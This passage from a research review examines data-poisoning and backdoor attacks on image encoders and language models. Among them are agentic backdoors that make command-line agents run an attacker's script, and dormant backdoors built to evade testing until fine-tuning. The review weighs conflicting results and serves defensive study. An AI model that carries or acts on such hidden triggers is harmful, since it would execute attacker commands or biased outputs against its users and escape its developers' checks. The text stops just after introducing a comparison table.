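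### Disagreement between laboratories

The percentages in the table rise from 9% to more than 90% in a few years, but this may not reflect steady progress by attackers, because the groups also tested one another's attacks on versions of ImageNet-100 and got conflicting results. Where the table gives a range, it covers several pre-training methods.

| Attack | Tested by its own authors | Tested by Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Tested by Li and colleagues | Tested by Chen and colleagues |
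|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha's patch | 9–29% | 5.5% | 5.5–10.2% | 33.9–70.2% |
| CTRL | 20.4–39.2% | 28.8% | – | 0.1–4.7% |
| CorruptEncoder | 96.2% | – | – | 20.4–55.1% |

Chen and colleagues even used an improved version of CorruptEncoder. The groups' results differ partly because they measured success at different times. In Chen and colleagues' runs, CorruptEncoder reached 60% to 80% in the first 50 to 100 passes through the data and then often declined, and they report only the final figure. They also blurred some of the training pictures, as many developers do, which damages CTRL's faint pattern. When they left out blurring on CIFAR-10, as Li and colleagues had, CTRL's success with SimCLR rose from 22.0% to 81.1%.

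Each research group found its own attack to be the strongest in nearly every comparison, so the ranking of attacks is not very reliable. It is safer to conclude that poisoning 0.5% of the pre-training images can install a strong backdoor under some ordinary training settings, and that modest changes to those settings can remove most of its effect.

The poison may also contribute little to a high success rate. Chen and colleagues tested BLTO, an attack that uses a neural network to generate its trigger, and it succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. But the same trigger fooled probes on clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time, because its features already resembled those of the attacker's class.

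### Models trained on images and captions

Some encoders learn from pictures with captions instead of pairs of crops. CLIP, the best-known example, trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption get similar features. A developer can then train a linear probe on the image features. A developer can also use the model "zero-shot", without any target training, by comparing a picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a stop sign" and choosing the closest.

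When training images come with captions, an attacker can use the captions much like labels. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) added pictures with captions describing the wrong class to two web datasets. Three poisoned examples among 3 million caused about 40% of zero-shot models to misclassify one targeted picture as the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000 possible classes. With 15 among 15 million, the figure was 20%. The attacker must have the exact picture in advance because the attack adds it to the training data.

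Backdoor attacks required more poisoned images. About half of those on zero-shot models succeeded when 300 of the 3 million images (0.01%) contained the trigger. Neither kind of attack significantly lowered zero-shot accuracy on ordinary images.

Carlini and Terzis also trained linear probes on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For the targeted attack, the probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot model was. But a backdoor could work on the zero-shot model and fail on the probe. Carlini and Terzis don't explain this difference, but the poison may move triggered pictures towards the captions of the attacker's class without moving them close enough to that class's ordinary pictures, which the probe learns from. Zero-shot success rates may therefore overstate the danger to a developer who adapts the model with labelled pictures.

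Their experiments also examined whether the backdoor depends on the proportion of poisoned examples or on their number. The researchers measured how similarly the encoder represents two unrelated pictures when both carry the trigger, which takes far fewer training runs to estimate than attack success. With 300 poisoned examples, the similarity hardly changed as the dataset grew from 50,000 pictures to 3 million. With 75, it stayed high up to about a million pictures and then declined. Larger models were easier to poison: an encoder with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.

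Later attacks designed for image-only data also work on captioned data. Chen and colleagues trained CLIP models on 50,000 image-caption pairs, 250 of them poisoned, and their attack had a 100% success rate. The poisoned pairs made up 0.5% of the training set, though the paper gives the figure as 0.05%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that CorruptEncoder outperformed Carlini and Terzis's backdoor on captioned data, especially when few captions mentioned the attacker's class.

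### An attack without a trigger

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) proposes a targeted attack on unlabelled pre-training data. The attacker picks specific clean images and a wrong class for each, then creates poisoned images by combining each clean image with images of that class. Random crops of the poisoned images then pair the two, and the encoder learns to give them similar features.

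Formally, this is a two-level optimisation problem. The outer level chooses the poison that makes the adapted classifiers give the answers the attacker wants, and the inner level trains the encoder on that poison. Solving it exactly would require training a new encoder for every candidate poison, so Liu, Jia and Gong use an approximation suited to contrastive learning. They report high success rates on several target tasks at once, with little loss of accuracy on other images.

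The success rates two other groups reported for this attack do not measure its original version. Li and colleagues found rates of only 1.0% to 1.4% on ImageNet-100, about what guessing would give, but they tested whether a trigger worked on any picture, which the attack does not attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues got 44.4% to 76.7% after adding a patch to the attack.

### Linear probing and full fine-tuning

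Nearly all of these studies froze the encoder, which makes a backdoor most likely to survive. Li and colleagues directly compared training only the classifier with training all the weights when adapting a poisoned SimCLR encoder to CIFAR-10.

| Trigger at test time | What the developer trains | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Classifier only | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| Weaker | Whole model | 84.4% | 65.1% |
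| Stronger | Classifier only | 81.1% | 86.3% |
| Stronger | Whole model | 84.5% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning made the model more accurate and reduced the backdoor's success, but at least 83% of the effect remained. This fits the linear account of clean adaptation, in which target data that never contain the trigger do little to correct the model's response to it. The smaller difference in the table may be noise. In another test with the weaker trigger, success was only 36%, so results vary a good deal between runs or settings. Because the pre-training and target data both came from CIFAR-10, fine-tuning had less to change than it would on a new task.

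Saha and colleagues' test of a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture, suggests the opposite. When they fine-tuned the whole model on 1% of the labels, the backdoor raised the average number of false positives from 13 to only 82, less than 2% of the test pictures. But the encoder never learned to match two views of a picture, so the small increase may be due to the pre-training method instead of the fine-tuning, a question Saha and colleagues leave open.

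### Small datasets and familiar target tasks

Many of the experiments used the same small dataset for pre-training and for the target task. This favours the attacker, because the encoder has already learned exactly the classes that the probe will need, including the attacker's own. CorruptEncoder's results on pets and flowers suggest that the attack does not depend on it. Chen and colleagues made the gap wider still by adapting encoders pre-trained on ImageNet-100 to less and less similar data:

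| Target task | MoCo v2: clean accuracy | MoCo v2: attack success | SimSiam: clean accuracy | SimSiam: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 68.3% | 84.8% | 66.5% | 97.1% |
| Other ImageNet classes | 61.1% | 77.1% | 54.7% | 84.3% |
| STL-10 | 70.2% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 52.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.2% | 42.9% | 53.5% | 49.8% |

The attack's success rate fell with distance but remained far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing on the last two tasks, which have ten classes each.

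The attacker's larger advantage in these tests is knowing the target task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took their three pictures from the task's own test set, and Chen and colleagues also used pictures from the target data to guide the poison. An attacker could photograph three foreign speed limit signs instead, but would still need to know that somebody will use the source data to recognise them. Li and colleagues came closer to testing an attacker without this knowledge when they poisoned CIFAR-100 and adapted the encoder to CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 55.7% on clean pictures and 20.5% on pictures with the trigger. Some of that drop may come from the trigger distorting the picture, as it did with the sticker on Swedish signs.

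The small size of the pre-training set is a more serious objection. ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 pictures, while Saha and colleagues mention an encoder trained on a billion. They also tested the attack on the full ImageNet dataset of 1.3 million pictures, poisoning every picture of a Rottweiler, or 0.1% of the total. The probe then labelled about 2% of triggered test pictures as Rottweilers, up from 0.1% with a clean encoder. The effect is real but weak, and the stronger methods that came later might do better.

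An attacker trying to poison a set of one million traffic-sign photographs would need 5,000 poisoned images if success depends on their share of the set and the required share is 0.5%. If success depends on the absolute number instead, as Carlini and Terzis found for captioned data, several hundred might be enough, but no study has matched their result for encoders trained on images alone. The image-only studies also mostly used ResNet-18, a small network by current standards. Larger image-text models were easier to poison, so results on small networks may understate the risk.

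## Experiments that poison the text used to train language models

The vision experiments don't settle whether an attacker must poison a certain share of the source data or a certain number of items. They also don't settle whether the poison survives when the developer retrains the whole model instead of only a classifier on top of it. Experiments on language models provide some evidence on both questions.

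Post-training is a form of transfer learning that adapts a language model to answer requests, using far less data than pre-training did. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for example, describes models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text and then on about 144,000 example responses. Developers often update every weight during post-training, so the effects of poisoning aren't protected as they would be in a frozen encoder. Post-training also changes the format of the text by wrapping each conversation in a template that the attacker may never have seen.

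The change of task also makes poisoning harder to measure. A model without safety training will often continue a harmful request with harmful text even if it has not been poisoned, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers cannot be detected until after post-training. Researchers who want earlier results choose behaviour that would be odd at any stage, such as gibberish or a sudden change of language. The results below suggest that some behaviours survive post-training much better than others.

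### From poisoned web text to a chatbot

Zhang and colleagues ran the first test of the whole process, from poisoned pre-training to a finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, copying the design of OLMo, an openly documented family of language models. The post-training data were clean. The poison consisted of made-up conversations in the formats of five other chatbots, all different from the format used in post-training. They trained a separate set of models for each of four attacks, with poison making up 0.1% of the pre-training tokens.

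| Aim of the attack | Trigger needed? | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the user's private prompt | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Prefer one product, or assert a false fact | No | Preferences shifted towards the attacker's choice |

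The third attack failed by Zhang and colleagues' measure, but the trigger still affected the models' replies. Poisoned models often answered a triggered harmful request with incoherent text, which a safety classifier doesn't label unsafe. The models may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complicated as a coherent harmful answer, or safety training may have overwritten the pattern. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't show that a more capable model would be safe.

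The researchers also lowered the poisoning rate in tenfold steps, but only for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. At 0.001%, or a million tokens out of 100 billion, the effect was still clear after post-training. Nobody knows how low the rate could go for the other two attacks that persisted. Gibberish is probably the easiest behaviour to implant, since the model only has to produce incoherent text.

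Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, later repeated part of this work. They retrained the OLMo-2-1B model on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments in the same training run, one of which was poisoning. They used 0.1% poison for the prompt-repeating attack and 0.01% for the gibberish attack. Both backdoors worked, and without the triggers the model behaved much like an unpoisoned one. The ten experiments could have affected one another, but a separate test found such interactions negligible.

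Bordt and Pawelczyk replicated only the first half of the earlier result, that the poison installs the backdoors. They tested the model before any safety tuning, so they did not confirm that the backdoors persist after it. They also generated the poison with the original code, so the replication checks the training and measurement more than the design of the attack.

### A fixed number of documents

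*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, which would make poisoning harder as datasets grow. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pre-trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data, again using the gibberish backdoor. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats.

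For models of every size, the attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The result changed little across model sizes, even though this share fell by a factor of more than 20.

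Model size and dataset size increased together in most of these runs. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, so their size could have offset the extra clean data, as Souly and colleagues suggest. To separate the two effects, they also trained the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of data. The number of poisoned documents still mattered more than their share of the dataset, but those runs varied the amount of data only fourfold. The largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, whereas commercial developers train on trillions, so the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at that scale is an extrapolation.

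The same pattern appeared when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples in total, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. A formula that they fitted to the results is

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. Under this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 means that the attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for the same success rate. But the formula also predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the numbers measured. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas could fit the same data, so the slow growth is more credible than the exact values.

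### What further clean training did

The 250-document result applies to models straight after pre-training. Souly and colleagues did not post-train those models, and they say their work does not show whether such backdoors would survive post-training. Their evidence on persistence comes from the language-switching backdoor, which they planted in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published copies saved during training, so Souly and colleagues could resume pre-training with poison mixed in.

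In one test, the model received five batches made up entirely of poison, about 5,000 sequences, and then trained on clean pre-training data again. The attack's success declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The linear account of clean adaptation predicts exponential decay along any single direction. A backdoor spread over many directions that decay at very different rates could produce a roughly logarithmic decline overall, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

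Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German when given a string that only resembled the trigger. These false activations quickly disappeared during clean training, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. An early attack may therefore be harder to find by the end of pre-training, because a tester would need to guess the trigger more closely.

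Souly and colleagues tested three ways of mixing poisoned text into the training data. The backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first but then decayed at different speeds. One weakened faster than another early on, yet was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers do not claim to know which features of the mixture caused these differences.

Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better than general clean training. Training the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced attack success almost to zero, and 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers intended this as a small-scale imitation of safety training, with German answers standing in for harmful ones. The comparison is reasonable for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because developers already train models against giving them.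 The result is less reassuring for other backdoors, since a developer who doesn't suspect a language-switching attack has little reason to collect German questions with English answers.

### A backdoor in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent that issues commands to a computer download and run a script controlled by the attacker. The researchers pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. Each model then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

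The experiments compared two triggers. One was a rare string absent from ordinary text, so the attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which can appear in a request without the attacker doing anything. The path trigger worked as well on new paths as on those in the poisoned text, so the model had learned the general pattern.

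In the headline figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issues the command at least once in 32 attempts. The table also gives the average success rate for a single attempt. All figures are averages over three training runs, measured after the last stage of post-training.

| Model size | Ordinary text: 32 attempts | Ordinary text: single attempt | Rare string: 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
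|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works can make a weak attack look strong. If attempts were independent and each had an 8% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once about 93% of the time (1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93). The backdoor in the largest model was much stronger and worked in about half of single attempts.

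Some prompts were much more vulnerable than others, however, so the attempts were not independent. If every attempt had had a 1.8% chance of success, the rare string would have succeeded at least once on about 44% of prompts, but it did so on only 10.5%. The successes must have been concentrated on a small group of prompts, on which the agent issued the command in roughly 17% of attempts. The researchers justify the 32-attempt measure on the grounds that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times. That measure suits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but the single-attempt rate better describes the risk of each encounter.

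The gap between the triggers may also reflect the prompts used to test them. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, some of which asked for a remote script, so the attacker's command was close to what the user wanted. The researchers tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. Clean models never issued the attacker's command on either set of prompts, which shows that the poison was responsible. But the reported controls for the poisoned models do not include the same setup requests with a different company's path, so some of the 92.7% could come from the type of request rather than the trigger.

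Testing these models straight after pre-training would have missed much of the danger. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, success in 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pre-training to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The backdoor relied on the model responding as an agent, which the model had not learned to do until clean fine-tuning. Later training stages changed the success rate very little. Tests of ordinary ability would not have revealed the poisoning either, since the poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and 58.3% on standard benchmarks.

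### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

Each poisoned document in the table above states a rule in ordinary prose, that a certain action goes with a certain situation. The researchers compared this with poison that demonstrates the behaviour in sample conversations, as Zhang and colleagues' did. With demonstrations, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% in 32 attempts for the file-path trigger (0.1% in a single attempt) and 0.0% for the rare string.

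*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* offers a possible explanation. A demonstration teaches a pattern of response, and clean post-training also teaches such patterns by showing the model how to respond in conversations. A stated rule is more like a fact about the world. Post-training can teach an agent to use its tools without contradicting that fact, and the agent can then apply it in a format absent from the poisoned text.

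The explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares only the results of the two kinds of poison, not what the models learned from them. The two sets also differed in variety, with 50 document styles for the stated rule and 20 for the demonstrations. Demonstrations do not always fail, since the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived post-training. They may be enough to teach a simple response but too weak to teach a specific command. Whatever the explanation, the more effective poison is also harder to filter out, because ordinary prose looks less like an attack than a staged conversation does.

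### Fixed number or fixed share

These studies seem to disagree about how much poison an attacker needs. Zhang and colleagues report it as a share of the training data, while Souly and colleagues report a number of documents and argue that the share is the wrong measure. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also tested 250 documents, in five combinations of three model sizes and two triggers, and every attack failed after post-training.

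Much of the disagreement disappears when the amounts of poisoned text are measured in tokens. The 250 documents in the gibberish study averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the poisoning rates and document counts stated in the agent study imply an average of about 200. The agent study's 250 documents therefore contained roughly an eighth as much text.

| Study | Behaviour | Poisoned tokens | Clean post-training? | Result |
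|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 | No | Worked at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 1,000,000 | Yes | Clear effect |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | 100,000 | Yes | No clear effect |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Attacker's command | about 500,000 | Yes | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |

The gibberish results are consistent with one another, since 420,000 tokens lies between an amount that clearly worked and one that did not. Zhang and colleagues used the same dataset size throughout, so the number and the share of poisoned tokens rose together, and their results can't show which matters. The last row suggests that a more specific behaviour needs more poison, at least if it has to survive post-training. But that row comes from a single training run of the 4-billion model with the rare string, and the single-attempt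 rate was only 0.07%.

The agent study includes three runs that come closer to a direct test. Each used 50,000 documents and the rare string, but with different sizes of model and dataset:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

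The number of documents alone does not explain the three results, because they are not similar. The share alone does not explain them either, because the smallest model was not the most vulnerable. However, each row is one training run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely. At 0.1% poison, the three runs of the 4-billion model with this trigger gave results from 3.8% to 20.0%. The fixed-number result is therefore well supported for gibberish before post-training, but it has not been convincingly tested for complex behaviour after post-training.

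### The effect of model size

Reports about model size also conflict because the studies hold different things constant. In the agent study, all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, and attack success rose with model size for both triggers. Zhang and colleagues also used the same data for every size, but found a clear increase only for the prompt-repeating attack. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data and found no clear trend.

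These findings are compatible. A larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, which would raise the attack's success rate when the data stay the same and could offset the extra clean data when larger models train on more. The gibberish attacks also succeeded so often that model size could make little difference. The evidence gives no reason to expect large models to be safer, and Carlini and Terzis's results on image encoders looked similar. It doesn't establish how fast vulnerability grows with model size, because the largest model in any of these pre-training experiments had 13 billion parameters.

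### When clean post-training removes a backdoor

In the agent study, preference training left the backdoor almost unchanged. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that made models answer harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in their fine-tuning set (2%) gave over 90% success. Clean preference training then brought success close to zero in models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, both with direct preference optimisation and with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model trained on human preferences.

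The studies differ in where the poison entered, but also in what the clean training taught. The table brings together the cases described above.

| Behaviour | Later clean training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Helpful and harmless conversations | Survived |
| Harmful answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Helpful and harmless conversations | No measurable effect left |
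| Answering in German (Souly and colleagues) | English answers to German questions | Almost gone in Pythia |
| Harmful answers (Sanderson and colleagues) | Preferences for harmless answers | Almost gone |
| Attacker's command, stated as a rule (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) | General, safety and command-line tasks | Survived |

Clean training removed the backdoors whose behaviour it directly discouraged, as Zhan and colleagues' gradient account would predict. Safety training discourages harmful answers with or without a trigger, but ordinary post-training data does not discourage gibberish after a rare string.

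The last row is harder to explain this way. About half of the main fine-tuning set consisted of command-line and coding examples, and the reinforcement learning rewarded correct commands, so it would not have rewarded the attacker's command. Training in the same field as the backdoor evidently did not remove it. The researchers' idea that a stated rule survives as a belief would explain this, but so might the larger amount of poison or its introduction during pre-training. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

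Sanderson and colleagues then poisoned the preference data as well. With direct preference optimisation, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100% success on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone gave 0%, and poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave 92.8%. They describe the combined attack and the preference-only attack as having equal budgets of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the two attacks do not use the same number of poisoned examples. The 0.5% of refusals is about 22 examples.

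The effect was more striking with PPO. Neither poisoned fine-tuning data nor poison in 5% of the preference data did much alone, but together they produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. The combination did not have this effect on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. A developer who tested each dataset separately could conclude that both were harmless.

From these results, Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates the first backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments do not quite show this, because the poisoned preference training came directly after the poisoned fine-tuning, with no clean preference training in between. Their three-stage experiment is a better test because it included that step, and the later poison then failed to revive the backdoor. So preference poison can preserve or strengthen a backdoor that is still active,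 but it is less certain whether it can restore one that clean training has suppressed.

All of this poison was in post-training data. The same interaction could occur between pre-training poison and a small amount of preference poison, and Sanderson and colleagues suggest studying this in later work.

### When clean examples help the attacker

The effect of clean examples depends on where they come in training, and in some cases they make the poison more efficient instead of diluting it.

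Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in each training batch and found that the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when that share was higher. This may be because the model updates its weights once per batch, so a higher share concentrates the same number of poisoned examples in fewer updates. With batches of 1,024 sequences, for example, 1,000 poisoned examples influence about ten updates at 10% poison but only two at 50%.

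A few hundred poisoned documents among billions of tokens will rarely share a batch, so adding clean data to a large corpus should not make an attack more effective. Souly and colleagues expect this effect to disappear in realistic attacks. It still helps to explain why a low poisoning rate does not in itself protect a model.

Clean examples can also teach a model when to misbehave. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. They matched each poisoned example with a clean one that paired a harmful request without the trigger with a refusal. The trigger was therefore the main difference between the requests the model was trained to answer and those it was trained to refuse, and the fine-tuned models refused almost all harmful requests without it. The experiment always used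 equal numbers of the two kinds of example, so it does not measure how much the refusals helped the attack.

The same design limits what the experiment can show about dilution. The researchers increased the clean data a hundredfold by adding harmless instructions, which do not contradict the backdoor. A hundredfold increase in refusals might have had a different effect.

The order of clean and poisoned data also mattered. Fine-tuning on clean data after the poison eventually brought the attack's success rate close to zero. When the clean data came first, the backdoor was harder to plant, and 20 poisoned examples that could plant it at the start of training failed at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for why earlier clean training has this effect.

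### Poison in one task that changes another

In most of the attacks so far, the poison contains an example or description of the behaviour the attacker wants, in roughly the situation where it should appear. A developer might catch it by checking the data on sensitive topics. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that leaves those data clean and puts the poison in examples of a different task.

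The attack alters reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Many developers fine-tune models on public collections of these traces, where each example contains a question, a trace and an answer. The attacker changes some of the traces in an existing collection and publishes the result, leaving every question and answer as it was. The logic of the altered traces still leads to the correct answer, so this is a form of clean-label poisoning, and checking the answers against a key would not reveal it.

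A model trained on the altered traces learns a habit that it then applies to other tasks. In one example, altered traces for organic chemistry questions lead the model to make biased recommendations when a user asks about online privacy, even though the training data contain no examples of the privacy task. Other versions of the attack introduced conceptual errors or security flaws in computer code. Chaudhari and colleagues tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and report success rates above 70% on the target tasks.

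Like the product-preference attack of Zhang and colleagues, this attack targets a whole topic. Zhang's team planted the preference in conversations that compared the products in question, whereas here the model transfers the bias from one subject to another by itself. The attacker still has to choose the target topic in advance and know that developers will fine-tune on traces of this kind.

Training on the poisoned datasets also raised the models' scores on three standard reasoning tests by 10% to 15%. Most of the gain probably comes from the sound reasoning that the attack leaves in place. But a developer who compares models before and after training would see an improvement and might adopt the dataset because of it.

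## Experiments in which the attacker trains the source model

An attacker who trains and publishes the source model can choose its training objective, whereas one who poisons web images or text cannot control how developers train on them. The attacker can also simulate the adaptation a developer is likely to use and adjust the weights until the backdoor survives it. An early sign of this advantage came from the BadNets experiment, in which scaling up a few weights strengthened the backdoor without more poisoned data.

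These experiments measure how much misbehaviour an adapted model can inherit, not what an attacker can achieve by poisoning data alone. They apply to the traffic-sign case if the team downloads a ready-made encoder. In *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), the attacker can be either the company that trained the encoder or a third party who alters someone else's clean encoder and republishes it.

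### Attacks that rely on parts of the model staying the same

The earliest of these attacks exploits the layers that developers freeze. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced the "latent backdoor", which ties a trigger to the features that an inner layer produces for the attacker's chosen class. The published model need not output that class. For example, an attacker could plant a backdoor in a face-recognition model for a person it does not yet recognise. The backdoor activates when a developer adds that person as a class and trains the last layers on clean photographs.

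To see why it survives, write the adapted model as g(f(x)), where f is the frozen part and g is the part that the developer trains. If the attacker has arranged that

f(triggered image) = f(image of the chosen class)

then both images get the same output from every possible g. No choice of clean target data can separate them. If the match is only approximate and g is linear with weights w, the two scores differ by at most the length of w times the distance between the features.

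Yao and colleagues tested the attack on digits, faces, irises and traffic signs. They assumed that the developer follows the publisher's advice on which layers to freeze, which was plausible at the time because tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested training only the last layer. Training several layers was the only one of the four defences they tried that disrupted the backdoor, and it could lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) cite a fall in the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% when the developer trains every layer.

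Language models store a separate vector, or embedding, for each token in their vocabulary. If a rare word never appears in the fine-tuning data, its embedding gets almost no gradient and hardly changes. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita and colleagues use such words as triggers and give them embeddings that the model readily associates with the attacker's class. This is a concrete case of the linear account of clean adaptation, although fine-tuning can still change the later layers.

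BadEncoder links the trigger to the attacker's class at the encoder's output. Jia and colleagues alter a clean encoder so that pictures with the trigger get features similar to those of a few reference pictures from that class, such as stop signs found online, while keeping the features of ordinary pictures nearly unchanged. The attacker needs no labels or access to the developer's data, and can build several triggers for different tasks into one encoder.

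In these tests, the developer freezes the encoder and trains a classifier on its features. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by no more than 1% in most experiments. Jia and colleagues also reported high success rates after altering two public encoders, one from Google and the other CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures. An attacker can therefore compromise a very large model without paying for its pre-training or tampering with its data.

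### Whether an absent trigger is safe from fine-tuning

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, class all three of these attacks as erasable by fine-tuning. They argue that a backdoor is especially fragile when its trigger is absent from the target data, because nothing in training then maintains it. Kurita and colleagues assume the opposite, that a backdoor is least likely to be erased when the target data do not contain its trigger.

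Both can be right about different models. A rare word has its own embedding, which training on other words does not update. An image patch passes through the same filters as the rest of the picture, so training on clean pictures can change the model's response to the patch.

Wang and colleagues choose a trigger that a clean encoder already represents similarly to the attacker's chosen class, then alter the encoder to strengthen the resemblance. Clean pictures of that class in the target task's data should then help preserve the response to the trigger during fine-tuning. The researchers tested four pre-trained models on six target tasks, fine-tuning the whole model, and report success rates of nearly 100% on most tasks. The attacker needed no more than ten reference pictures of the chosen class.

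Part of this success may come from the trigger itself rather than the altered weights, because a trigger chosen this way could also fool classifiers built on a clean encoder, as the BLTO trigger did.

### Backdoors that stay dormant until adaptation

A developer might test a downloaded model for backdoors before adapting it. Two attacks from 2026 are designed to evade such tests by keeping the trigger harmless until the developer adapts the model.

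*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks visual prompt learning, a low-compute form of adaptation that leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the version studied, the developer trains only a border of pixels, called a prompt, and puts it around every input picture. A fixed table maps some of the model's original classes to those of the target task. The backdoor activates only when a picture has both a learned border and the trigger. The attacker achieves this by imitating the developer's prompt learning while preparing the model.

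The attack succeeded on 98.66% of triggered pictures after a ResNet-50 model was adapted to CIFAR-10. Before adaptation, the trigger's success rate in one test was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. The two rates come from different tasks. Random guessing would give 0.10% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, on which the model was pre-trained, and 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but this difference explains little of the increase to 98.66%.

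BadBone still depends on a good guess about the target task. The attacker needs pictures similar to the developer's, and the developer has to use the table of classes that the publisher recommends. Yang and colleagues found that the attack still works with forms of prompt other than the one used to prepare it. When the attacker had only a poor substitute for the target data, the trigger worked, but the adapted model was almost useless at its ordinary task, which a developer would notice. Because all the weights stay frozen, the result is little evidence of whether the attack works under fine-tuning.

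Poison-then-Hide is an attack on developers who fine-tune the whole model. Jin and colleagues train an encoder on the expected target task and the backdoor together, using a trigger chosen to work after simulated fine-tuning. Before release, they suppress the encoder's response to the trigger, and fine-tuning on clean data later restores it.

The next table compares this attack with three earlier ones on ResNet-50 encoders fine-tuned to recognise 45 kinds of scene in aerial photographs. Hibernated Backdoor is meant to align the gradients of clean and malicious training, and Finetuning-Activated Backdoor searches for weights that fine-tuning will turn into a backdoor.

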